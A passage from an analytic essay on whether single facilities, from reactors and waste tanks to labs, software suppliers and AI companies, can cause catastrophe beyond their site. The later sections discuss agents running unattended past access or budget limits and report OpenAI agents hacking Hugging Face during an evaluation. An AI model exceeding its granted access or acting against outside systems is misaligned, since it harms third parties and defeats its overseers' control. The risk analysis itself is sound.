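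### Melted cores behind barriers

At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down automatically and then lost cooling water. Decay heat melted part of the core, but the reactor building stayed intact. The encyclopedia article *Three Mile Island accident* reports that the core held 64 million curies of iodine-131 and that less than 20 curies escaped to the atmosphere. According to the European Nuclear Society, the steel reactor vessel and the containment around it kept in almost all the fission products.

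NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average extra dose of 1 millirem, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. A person standing at the site boundary throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem, comparable to a year of natural background radiation there. Investigators found no detectable health effects.

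In terms of the formula, the accident had a high damage ratio and a tiny leak path factor. This is good evidence that a containment can work, but it covers only one sequence of events. The NRC noted in an older version of its account that in a worst-case accident, melting fuel could breach the containment walls and release massive amounts of radioactivity.

The clean-up also showed why a total in becquerels can mislead. In July 1980, staff deliberately vented 43,000 curies (about 1.6 PBq) of krypton that had remained in the building. Its activity was more than 2,000 times that of the iodine release, but krypton does not settle on grass or collect in the thyroid. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, noble gases such as krypton and xenon give a dose 100,000 to 10 billion times lower than inhaled plutonium particles of equal activity.

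The containments at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, performed much worse. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 triggered the shutdown of three operating reactors, and the tsunami that followed disabled their cooling. Decay heat then caused most of the damage. Hot metal around the fuel reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in the reactor buildings. Radioactive material escaped through leaks and through vents that operators opened to relieve gas pressure.

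UNSCEAR (2020) estimates that 2 to 8% of the iodine-131 and 1 to 3% of the caesium-137 in the three Fukushima Daiichi cores escaped to the atmosphere. Those percentages imply that the cores together held roughly 700 PBq of caesium-137, about two and a half times as much as Chernobyl's damaged reactor. Because a smaller fraction escaped, the caesium-137 release was still only about a fifth of Chernobyl's, based on the average of published estimates, or closer to an eighth, based on the 10 PBq estimate that UNSCEAR uses to calculate doses.

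The next table compares release fractions for individual substances. It draws on UNSCEAR, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires* (2021) by ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority.

| Substance | Behaviour in an accident | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-133 | Gas | About 100% | 61% to nearly all |
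| Iodine-131 | Evaporates easily | 50–60% | 2–8% |
| Caesium-137 | Evaporates from hot fuel | 20–40% | 1–3% |
| Strontium-90 | Mostly stays in fuel | 4–6% | Under 0.001% |
| Plutonium-239 | Mostly stays in fuel | 1.5–3.5% | Too little to quantify |

In both accidents, the more volatile substances escaped in larger shares, but the shares also depended heavily on what forced the material out. The share of its strontium that Chernobyl released was thousands of times larger than Fukushima's. The explosion and graphite fire at Chernobyl lifted about 6 tonnes of fuel fragments, containing strontium and plutonium, into the air. The cores at Fukushima melted, but no explosion tore the fuel itself apart, so these substances mostly stayed where they were.

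Winds blowing out to sea also helped Japan. UNSCEAR estimates that about 80% of the caesium released to the air fell on the Pacific. If the wind had carried all the caesium inland, about five times as much might have fallen on Japan from the same source term. The worst contamination on land, north-west of the plant, came from a release on 15 March that passed through rain and possibly snow.

Leaking water also carried some material directly into the sea. ASNR estimates this release at 3.5 to 5.6 PBq of caesium-137. According to UNSCEAR, peak concentrations in the water near the plant were 1,000 to 10,000 times the highest in any sea after Chernobyl. But the ocean is much larger than the area around the outlet, so those peaks are a poor measure of the danger to other countries.

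The same release can also produce very different doses, depending on what people eat and how quickly authorities act. The average thyroid dose to people evacuated around Chernobyl was about 500 milligrays, compared with 0.8 to 15 at Fukushima. The gap exceeds the roughly tenfold difference in iodine releases. ASNR notes that most Japanese cattle were in barns and that food restrictions generally came in time, while cattle around Chernobyl were grazing and people drank contaminated milk.

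UNSCEAR found that no health damage among Fukushima residents had been directly attributed to radiation (UN Information Service, 2021). As after Chernobyl, much of the harm was disruption. ASNR counts about 118,000 people relocated, not including those who left voluntarily.

### A waste tank that exploded

Mayak's accident on 29 September 1957 is the closest historical case to the danger at Sellafield, because it involved stored waste and no chain reaction. The complex kept liquid waste in steel tanks inside a concrete trench, with water around the tanks to carry off heat. When one tank's cooling failed, its contents began to dry out. Judging by its composition, the waste gave off roughly 80 kilowatts of heat, enough to boil away about 3 tonnes of water a day. At that rate, 70 or 80 tonnes of waste would dry out in about a month.

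The final blast was a chemical explosion, which decay heat caused only indirectly. The waste contained sodium nitrate, which supplies oxygen to a fire, and sodium acetate, which burns. Cochran and colleagues report that the dried salts reached 350°C and exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT. The explosion threw a metre-thick concrete lid 25 metres and ejected the tank's contents, about 740 PBq. It also damaged two neighbouring tanks, but the rest of the storage facility did not release its stock.

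About 90% of the ejected material fell near the tank, mostly as coarse particles. The remaining 74 PBq or so rose in a cloud about a kilometre high and drifted north-east. The cloud passed over three Soviet regions and reached the Tyumen area after 11 hours. The fallout formed a strip about 300 kilometres long and 30 to 50 kilometres wide.

The activity that travelled was close to the 85 PBq of caesium-137 from Chernobyl, but most of it came from shorter-lived substances. Cerium-144, which has a half-life of 285 days, and its short-lived decay product made up about two-thirds of the total. Much of the rest came from zirconium-95 and niobium-95, which decay faster still. Strontium-90 made up only 2.7%, or about 2 PBq, and caesium-137 less than 1%, because the complex had already removed most of the caesium from the waste. Total activity in the fallout fell tenfold within three years, after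 which strontium-90 was the main concern.

The accident was still a disaster for people nearby. Some 23,000 square kilometres, home to 270,000 people, received strontium-90 above 3.7 kBq/m², about twice the background from weapons tests. Officials eventually evacuated about 10,700 people from areas with more than twenty times that level. Residents of the most contaminated villages, whom officials evacuated within ten days, received estimated external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligrays, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. All the pine trees in a 20-square-kilometre area died within two years.

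The serious harm stayed within what is now Russia, where the whole strip lay, and there is no evidence of comparable contamination abroad. *Consequences in Norway of a hypothetical accident at Sellafield* (Ytre-Eide, Standring and colleagues, 2009) mentions another tank accident, near Tomsk in Siberia in 1993, with smaller consequences. Measurements from Chernobyl support the claim that one reactor can seriously affect several countries, but the evidence that a waste tank could do so comes from calculation.

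A release can be detected far beyond the area it seriously harms, so a map of every country that detected it would greatly exaggerate how far serious harm had spread. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe picked up ruthenium-106, another fission product. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* cites an estimated release of 250 TBq (0.25 PBq) and calculations that traced the cloud to the southern Urals. This was probably the largest accidental release from civilian reprocessing, but less than a three-hundredth of the ruthenium-106 that escaped from Chernobyl.

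### A hypothetical release from Sellafield

Norway's government asked its radiation authority to examine how an accident at Sellafield could affect Norway. The 2009 study by Ytre-Eide and colleagues calculated the fallout if the site's tanks of highly active liquor released 0.1%, 1% or 10% of their caesium-137. The 1% case is the most useful for comparison with Chernobyl.

The team started with 1,000 cubic metres of liquor at 6,280 TBq of caesium-137 per cubic metre. It then multiplied by 1.5 because British authorities had said that the liquor might become more concentrated. The result was

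1,000 × 6,280 × 1.5 = 9.4 million TBq = 9,400 PBq

A 1% release would therefore be 94 PBq of caesium, slightly more than the central estimate for the caesium released at Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident on record.

The researchers used weather data from October 2008, when a south-westerly wind blew from Britain towards Norway and brought heavy rain to its west coast. Fallout began there nine hours after the imagined release. The meteorologists considered this weather fairly typical of the season, though Bergen had 82% more rain than normal that month. A different wind would have sent the cloud elsewhere, perhaps over Britain or another nearby country.

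In the 1% case, Norway's west coast would receive 100 to 500 kBq/m² of caesium-137. After Chernobyl, it received only about 5 kBq/m², and the worst-hit mountain areas of Norway received about 100 kBq/m². ASNR gives 37 kBq/m² as the threshold for calling land contaminated after Chernobyl. By this standard, the scenario would be a serious emergency in a second country, even though it starts with liquid waste and not a running reactor.

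Fallout in the model is proportional to the release, so the coast receives about 10 to 50 kBq/m² in the 0.1% case and 1,000 to 5,000 kBq/m² in the 10% case. When Ytre-Eide and colleagues increased the particle radius from 2.2 to 8.6 micrometres in the 10% case, Norway received somewhat less caesium, but the west coast still received more than 100 kBq/m².

A later study, *Modelling environmental impacts of Cesium-137 under a hypothetical release of radioactive waste* (Lin, Couture and colleagues, 2019), used the same 1% scenario, rounded to 90 PBq, to model how caesium would move through a river. In the simulation, 127 kBq/m² fell on the Vikedal catchment in western Norway, and caesium in the water at the river's mouth peaked at about 9 becquerels per litre. Lakes along the river diluted the caesium and slowed its movement.

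The weak point in both studies is the assumption that 1% would escape. Ytre-Eide and colleagues assumed that an explosion and fire had released the material, but they did not say how these would start or estimate how likely they were. They chose a range for the final result instead of calculating a damage ratio, an airborne release fraction and a leak path factor, because the information needed for a detailed estimate was not public. According to the British parliamentary review they cite, earlier assessments had ranged from 0.01% of one tank to more than 10% of all the tanks. The top of that range is over 10,000 times the bottom, so most of the disagreement was about how much would escape rather than how much was stored.

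The Mayak accident gives a rough check on whether a 1% release is plausible. On the study's assumptions, if about 16 of Sellafield's 21 tanks were full, each full tank would have held nearly 600 PBq of caesium-137. A 1% release, or 94 PBq, would then require about 16% of one full tank's caesium to travel far from the site. At Mayak, about 10% of the tank's contents did so. A 1% release would therefore take an accident somewhat worse than Mayak in one tank, or accidents of similar severity in two.

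But Sellafield's liquor may be much harder to disperse. Mayak's tank contained an explosive mixture of nitrate and acetate once it dried out, and Ytre-Eide and colleagues note that the contents, construction and safety systems at Sellafield are different. If the liquor can no longer boil, as Walker said in 2013, decay heat alone could not dry out the tanks as it did at Mayak. A large release would then need another source of energy, such as a fire or an attack. The 10% case would require a severe event to affect several tanks at once.

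By April 2022 the stock had also fallen to less than a quarter of the amount assumed in the study. A 1% release would then have been 22 PBq and, in the same weather, would have deposited roughly 20 to 120 kBq/m² on Norway's west coast. An accident would have to disperse about 4% of the contents of all the tanks to match Chernobyl's caesium release.

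## Whether one facility can do great harm without a large stock

Every release described so far, including Chernobyl's, was limited by the stock it came from. But a facility can do great harm beyond its site without a large stock of dangerous material. In 1979 a Soviet military facility released less than a gram of bacteria and killed at least 66 people, and in 2024 a faulty file from one software company crashed millions of computers in under an hour and a half. An AI company's disks of weights and halls of computer chips contain no comparable stock, but that alone doesn't rule out great harm beyond its site.

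Harm from a single site can become large in three ways:

- The site holds a stock of harmful material, and an accident spreads part of it. The harm cannot exceed what the stored material is capable of doing.
- A small release multiplies outside the site, as an infection does. The harm depends on how fast it grows and how soon people contain it.
- The site is a central point connected to many targets, so a single action there reaches all of them. The harm depends on how many targets are connected and how badly the action affects each one.

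### Less than a gram of anthrax

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. The bacterium that causes it can survive for decades as a dry spore. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, tested that explanation by tracing where 66 of the patients spent the first week of April. Sixty of them had lived, worked or attended classes in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, with a military microbiology facility at its northern end. Some were reservists who first arrived at an army base in the strip on the morning of Monday 2 April. That Monday was the only day between their arrival and the first human illnesses when the wind blew along the strip. Sheep and cattle died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

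The evidence for what went wrong inside the facility is weaker. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it and that the machines then ran for several hours. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) also describes a filter failure during maintenance, but attributes the account to local sources.

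Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped. Even the low estimate is 4 billion spores, which is about 500,000 lethal doses if inhaling 8,000 spores kills half of those exposed. The release was therefore large when measured in doses rather than weight, so it is not a counterexample to the idea that great harm needs a large stock. People inhaled almost none of the spores, and the dose along the centre of the plume fell 40-fold between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source.

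Some people probably died after inhaling very few spores. At a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, about 2% of the 450 workers fell ill. Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the low doses point to a weaponised strain, but Sahl and colleagues found no sign of genetic engineering when they sequenced bacteria from two victims. Meselson and colleagues also showed that an ordinary strain could explain the deaths. If people vary in susceptibility as much as monkeys did in experiments, a dose of nine spores would kill about 2% of the people who inhaled it.

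New cases appeared for almost six weeks, but only because the disease can take that long to develop. Meselson and colleagues found no evidence that anyone caught it from another person, and spores that have settled on the ground rarely rise again in large numbers. Health workers gave out antibiotics and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. These measures may have saved some people who had already inhaled spores, but the number exposed hardly grew after the wind had carried the cloud away.

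A release of this kind can affect far more people. In 2019 a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its waste gas carried live *Brucella* bacteria into the surrounding district. According to Dhawan and colleagues, health officials had counted 10,528 infections by November 2020, with no reported deaths. People rarely catch brucellosis from one another, so the amount of bacteria that left the plant again limited the harm.

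### When a release multiplies

If each infected host infects others, the amount released matters much less. Let N₀ be the number of hosts that the release infects directly and R the average number that each infected host goes on to infect. After n rounds of spread, the number of new infections in that round is

N = N₀ × Rⁿ

A host can be a person, an animal or a whole farm. *The Transmissibility of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Commercial Poultry* gives realistic values of R for farms, with averages between 1.1 and 2.4 before controls in four bird flu outbreaks. The table shows the number of newly infected farms in the tenth round.

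| R | Release infects 1 farm | Release infects 10 farms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 1.9 | 610 | 6,100 |
| 2.4 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Let R be the average number of new infections each infection causes. A release ten times as large produces ten times as many infections, but raising R from 1.1 to 2.4 produces about 2,400 times as many new infections in the tenth round. At an R of 2.4, cutting the initial release by 90% delays the outbreak by fewer than three rounds. If R stays below 1, the outbreak dies out after an expected total of N₀ / (1 − R) infections, including the N₀ initial ones.

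The formula assumes that R stays constant and that hosts never run out. In practice, growth slows as fewer susceptible hosts remain, so the harm still has an upper limit. This limit depends on the population outside the facility, not on the amount stored inside.

Foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, provides a well-documented example. On 3 August 2007 tests confirmed it on a farm in Surrey, in southern England. The strain dated from 1967 and was no longer thought to be circulating in nature. But the Institute for Animal Health, a publicly funded laboratory, and Merial, a vaccine manufacturer, were both using it on a single site at Pirbright, 4.4 kilometres from the farm.

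*Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) concluded that the virus had most likely escaped from the waste pipes the two organisations shared. Merial disinfected its waste, but probably not completely, and relied on a treatment plant at the end of the pipes to kill any remaining virus. The pipes were old, and waste very likely leaked out before reaching the plant. Investigators thought that contractors' vehicles had then carried contaminated soil near the farm. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a review commissioned by the prime minister, reported that the government's inspector had known that live virus was probably entering the drains but trusted the final treatment.

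Merial was growing a total of 12,000 litres of the virus in 6,000-litre batches, while the institute was using small laboratory quantities. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's at five positions in its genetic sequence and from the institute's at six, which was too close for Spratt to tell which of the two it came from. Merial's large volume probably made a leak more likely, because so much virus is hard to disinfect completely. But once the virus had infected a herd, the amount at Pirbright no longer affected how many other farms it reached.

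In *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007* (2008), Cottam, Wadsworth and colleagues traced the spread by comparing virus samples from the infected farms. The pattern fitted a single escape followed by spread from farm to farm. On 12 September, four days after officials had declared the outbreak over, tests confirmed a new case well outside the original control zone. Its virus differed from the first farm's by nine genetic changes, about twice the average for one farm-to-farm step in an earlier outbreak. The researchers therefore predicted that the disease had passed through a farm nobody had found. Blood tests on nearby sheep then led investigators to a farm where the disease had been present for two to five weeks.

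Within hours of the first confirmed case, the government banned the movement of livestock across Britain, and officials began culling the next day. By the last case, on 30 September, eight premises had been infected and officials had culled 1,578 animals. Anderson credits the movement ban and the low density of livestock in Surrey with helping to limit the spread. He puts the cost at £47 million for the government department in charge and £100 million for the livestock industry. The farms directly involved lost only about £1.5 million, according to figures in *Quantifying the Risk of Localised Animal Movement Bans for Foot-and-Mouth Disease* (Schley, Gubbins and Paton, 2009). Most of the industry's losses came from the restrictions used to contain the disease.

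Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic did not start in a laboratory, but it shows how much worse an escape from one could be. The disease had reached at least 57 farms before anyone reported it, according to the National Audit Office (2005). It eventually infected 2,026 farms, as *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* reports, and led to the culling of at least six million animals. Anderson cites a total cost of £8 billion.

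The formula helps explain the difference. If the Pirbright site infected only the first farm in 2007, the other seven caught the disease from farms, which gives an average R of 7/8 and a total of 1 / (1 − 7/8) = 8. With the same R, an outbreak starting from 57 farms would have reached about 460. The 2001 outbreak reached more than four times that number, so late detection explains only part of the difference, and the disease must also have spread faster after its discovery than it did in 2007. Schley and colleagues note that critics blamed the government for being slow to ban livestock movements in 2001, and that the ban substantially reduced R.

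In November 2007, a faulty valve at Merial again let live virus into the drains at Pirbright. The site had improved its pipes by then, and they contained the virus. A barrier can therefore work as well against a contagious agent as against caesium, but even a tiny leak of a contagious agent can have much larger consequences.

The 2007 Pirbright outbreak stayed within a small part of England. The best evidence that a laboratory accident could spread a disease around the world is the influenza of 1977. A strain closely related to viruses from 1949 and 1950 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union after about two decades, then spread worldwide. Dhawan and colleagues treat it as an accidental release, possibly from vaccine work, and report that this became the widely accepted explanation. But nobody has identified the facility, so the 1977 influenza is weaker evidence than Pirbright of what one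 site can do. By contrast, when the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory more than once in 2004, authorities quarantined at least 747 people, and the official count was nine cases and one death.

### One supplier and many machines

The company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program, could send software updates to its customers' computers. It had no dangerous material on its premises, but in June 2017 hackers attached a destructive program called NotPetya to one of its updates. The White House later attributed the attack to the Russian military (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). NotPetya encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but its makers had deliberately left no way to recover the files, even for victims who paid.

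NotPetya could also copy itself from one machine to another by exploiting a known flaw in Windows that many organisations had not yet fixed. Columbia SIPA (2022), a university case study, explains that the hackers added a second tool, Mimikatz, which let NotPetya spread even to machines without the flaw. Mimikatz does this by collecting passwords from a computer's memory. In the formula, M.E.Doc's customer list made N₀ large and the copying tools made R large.

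The infected update came out on 22 June, and NotPetya struck on 27 June, spreading across large company networks within hours. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025), from a US programme on the security of industrial systems, reports damage in at least 65 countries at an estimated cost of $10 billion. In Ukraine the attack interrupted banks, power companies, airports and metro services. Elsewhere it hit the drug maker Merck, the shipping company Maersk and Russia's largest oil producer, according to EuRepoC (2023), a database of cyber incidents. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* reports that the attack affected loading systems at 76 of Maersk's ports.

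Nobody could recall NotPetya once it was spreading. It forced infected computers to restart, usually within an hour, and left them unusable, so they could no longer spread it. Companies disconnected their networks and then had to rebuild them. Maersk said it spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers (Fortune, 2018).

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its security software, which runs on customers' computers and regularly receives such files. The company's own checks had failed to catch the fault. When the software loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range and crashed Windows. The failure involved neither an attacker nor a program that copied itself. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27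 UTC.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, or about 109,000 for each minute the file was available. This was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the affected machines included computers at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights to, from or within the United States that day, and some hospitals postponed procedures, according to the news explainer *CrowdStrike failure*. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that machines running Linux or macOS kept working because they do not use that type of file.

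CrowdStrike could prevent further crashes by withdrawing the file, but this did not repair computers already stuck in a restart loop, many of which needed fixing by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online by 29 July. Most of the damage was therefore reversible within ten days, whereas caesium contamination lasts for decades.

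### Which version of the rule survives

A site cannot do great harm through a passive physical release unless it holds a large stock of the material, measured by its capacity for harm rather than its weight. Caesium and anthrax spores travel and settle, but they do not increase in quantity before they reach people.

A facility does not always need a large stock of hazardous material to do great harm. At Pirbright, an amount of virus too small for anyone to find led to an outbreak on eight farms. CrowdStrike and the supplier of M.E.Doc caused damage in many countries without holding a stock of anything hazardous.

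Counting CrowdStrike's connections to its customers' computers as a stock would make the rule fit this case, but the rule would then cover almost any company with customers. The connections do resemble a stock in one way, because CrowdStrike could change files on millions of computers long before 19 July, just as a reactor contains caesium long before an accident. But customers could have removed that ability by uninstalling the software, whereas a reactor's neighbours cannot remove its caesium. The connections also pass the walk-away test, since the computers would have kept running if CrowdStrike's staff had gone home on 18 July without scheduling the update.

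The counterexamples also have limits, because pathogens need hosts. The same leak at Pirbright would have caused no outbreak in a region without cattle, sheep or pigs, and a population with enough immunity can stop an outbreak that would otherwise grow.

Both software cases relied on wide adoption of the affected product, which the definition of a single-facility catastrophe rules out. CrowdStrike's failure does not qualify, because it crashed only computers that ran the company's software. NotPetya is a borderline case, because it got in through tax software that many Ukrainian businesses used but went on to disable port equipment and drug production unrelated to Ukrainian tax. Even so, it could disrupt only organisations that ran Windows and had networks it could cross.

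The harm also fell well short of the worst nuclear accidents in some respects. The Pirbright outbreak cost roughly £150 million and killed no people. The four cases are therefore better evidence that a site without a large stock can do harm far away than that it can cause a catastrophe. The evidence for catastrophe comes mainly from contagious disease. The 2001 epidemic shows how much an uncontained outbreak can cost, and the 1977 influenza shows how far one can spread.

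An AI company has nothing like a reactor core, but that does not settle whether it could cause a single-facility catastrophe. Copies of its model weights would need suitable hardware to run, much as the virus in Surrey needed cattle. The company's connections to outside systems also matter, especially now that AI agents have reached such systems without their developers intending it.

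## Whether AI harm always needs a further action

Copied weights do nothing until someone runs them, and a company's connections to outside systems do no damage until someone or something uses them. A supporter of the use-only answer can build on this to argue that no AI facility resembles a reactor:

1. A reactor's radioactive stock can escape through physical processes alone.
2. No physical process can make stored weights harm anyone.
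3. AI harm therefore needs a further action by a person, an organisation or a running AI system.
4. Each further action gives people a chance to intervene.
5. No AI facility is therefore dangerous in the way a reactor is.

The two claims about physical processes are right. At Fukushima Daiichi, decay heat melted the cores without any human action, and people would have had to act to prevent it. A disk of model weights can't cause harm until someone acts. It builds up no heat or pressure when unused, and it will eventually become unreadable.

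The claim that AI harm needs a further action is also true, but mostly because "further action" is such a broad term. It includes steps taken by a running AI system, so the claim would hold even if an agent escaped from a laboratory and shut down a power grid while everyone was asleep. The argument therefore depends on whether further actions give people a chance to intervene.

### When the staff leave

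The walk-away test gives very different results for the things a nuclear site or an AI company might leave unattended.

| Left unattended | What happens | What could prevent harm without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Large reactor, one day after shutdown | About 15 megawatts of decay heat boil off the water, then melt the fuel | Cooling that needs no staff or outside power |
| Waste tank like Mayak's, without cooling | The waste dries out in about a month and may explode | Waste too cool to boil, or without explosive salts |
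| Model stored on a disk | Nothing | Nothing needed |
| AI agents in the middle of tasks | They keep working | The task ends, money runs out, access expires or the power fails |

AI agents can now keep working for a long time. In May 2026 Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92, with "no additional guidance or corrections from a human" in the final run. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, and three colleagues examined this claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026). They pointed out that the instructions ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not defined what counted as human intervention or published the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

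Google's setup also included software that stopped and restarted stuck agents. This helps finish a job, but it removes one way an unattended run would otherwise end.

An unattended run lasts until it reaches its first limit. If B is the money left in the agents' account and c is their cost per hour, then

running time = the smallest of (time to finish the task, time until access expires, B / c)

Suppose the task would take a week, the agents' passwords expire after 24 hours, and they have $1,000 and spend $20 an hour. The run ends after 24 hours, when the passwords expire. If the agents can renew their passwords, the run lasts 50 hours, until the money runs out. If they can also charge another account, it lasts the full week. The company chooses all these settings, whereas the laws of physics determine how fast a reactor core heats up.

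An agent that keeps running is also much less dangerous than a reactor without cooling. The reactor will overheat whatever its operators were doing before they left. Most agents would finish writing a program or sorting some data, and would do harm only if their instructions, a mistake or a goal their developers did not intend led them to it.

### A radiation source in an abandoned clinic

An accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows that something can pass the walk-away test and still be a serious hazard. Around the end of 1985, a radiotherapy clinic moved out of its building and left behind a treatment machine with a sealed capsule of caesium-137. The capsule was unattended for almost two years and harmed nobody in that time.

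In September 1987 two men looking for scrap metal took the part of the machine that held the capsule and broke the capsule open. A scrap dealer bought the pieces, noticed that the material inside glowed blue, and shared it with relatives and friends. Four people died, and according to the IAEA's report on the accident, 249 of the roughly 112,000 people who came for radiation checks were contaminated.

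The capsule contained 50.9 terabecquerels, or about 16 grams of caesium-137. This was less than one five-thousandth of the amount in the Chernobyl core.

The building contained a stored hazard, even though the use-only argument is right that the capsule was not dangerous in the way a reactor is, because people had to take it and open it before it could injure the public. The capsule held 22 times the U.S. Department of Energy's Category 3 threshold for caesium-137. The department lets analysts exclude sealed sources that would survive an accident at the facility, but a capsule strong enough to survive a fire can still injure people if someone carries it off and opens it.

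The accident also shows that a chance to intervene can do little to prevent harm. The clinic's owners could have removed the machine, and the authorities could have checked where it was. The men who took the machine and the dealer who bought it could also have stopped, but none of them knew what it was. About two weeks after the theft, the dealer's wife suspected that the material was making people ill and took what remained to a health office. A physicist identified it as radioactive the next day.

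A file of weights differs from the capsule in ways that favour the use-only answer. Anyone with hand tools could release the caesium, and it injured people who had no idea what they were handling. Someone who found a disk of weights in an abandoned building would need suitable computers and some expertise to use it. Goiânia was also a disaster for one city rather than several countries. It therefore supports only the conclusion that something can be a stored hazard even if it needs a further action to cause harm. It doesn't show how much harm the weights of a powerful model could do if someone misused them.

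### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

The best-developed case for relying on people to intervene is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It argues that the benefits and risks of AI arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They use "normal" to mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and in ways that people can influence.

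Their argument starts with the steps between a new AI method and its effects on the world. Someone has to turn the method into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. Problems can surface at each stage. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had made. The consequences depended on what hospitals did with its predictions.

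Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A highly capable system could have very little power if nobody connected it to money, machinery or computer networks. People who expect AI to become superintelligent often assume that such a system would gain power anyway, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on preventing it from gaining power.

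Many of their methods come from ordinary engineering and computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. A fail-safe puts the system into a safe state when something goes wrong, and a circuit breaker halts it when it crosses a set threshold. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers for stock trading after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Designers can also make actions reversible so that people can undo mistakes.

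They expect organisations to test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot tried to steal paperclips after being told to fetch them as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate the thesis more strongly, omitting the word "primarily". They write that risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They add that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so a system could not overcome them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they concede that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

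This position is stronger than the observation that a file does nothing on its own. On this view, further actions might offer real protection because there are many of them, different people control them, and most are slow. The view also applies to very capable systems, so a new benchmark record would not refute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with nuclear power is one of the weaker parts of their argument. They think nuclear power, not nuclear weapons, is the right analogy for AI accidents, because the effects of reactor accidents "were felt locally". They infer that countries have little reason to race one another to adopt unsafe AI, since each would suffer most from its own accidents. This may be reasonable, because the Soviet Union did suffer most of the damage from Chernobyl. But the fallout also reached many other countries, so nuclear power is a poor example of a technology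 whose accidents stay local.

### Whether internal use counts as deployment

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that leading developers run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If risk arises at deployment, it matters whether this internal use counts as deployment.

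*AI as Normal Technology* does not define "deployment", but several passages suggest that it means supplying AI to outsiders. The essay lists deployers separately from model developers and describes innovation as creating products that consumers and businesses can use. The later guide gives the example of developers putting new capabilities into chatbots with hundreds of millions of users.

Other passages in the essay fit internal use better. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI development already relies heavily on AI. They also warn against "AI organizations", complex multi-agent systems that a developer controls and that operate alongside traditional organisations. This description could easily fit a large internal deployment. They list AI organizations among the practices that could worsen the risks by giving AI more autonomy and access to resources.

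Narayanan and Kapoor are more explicit in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025). They wrote it with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI rapidly automating AI research and becoming superintelligent. The article says that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres and technology companies. It also says that rapid gains in capability would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if they happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that what happens inside a developer can endanger the public, even though their general thesis barely addresses this.

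What the thesis implies depends on what deployment means. If it means release to outside users, an AI system that nobody outside the company can use should pose little risk to outsiders. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) itself describes an incident that is hard to reconcile with this, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, while they were not serving customers.

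If "deployment" includes any use that lets a model act, the thesis fits this incident easily. But then it gives no reason to think AI companies' own buildings are safe, because deployment happens there too. This broader meaning is more plausible, and it makes the thesis compatible with a version of the stored-hazard answer that is about running systems.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

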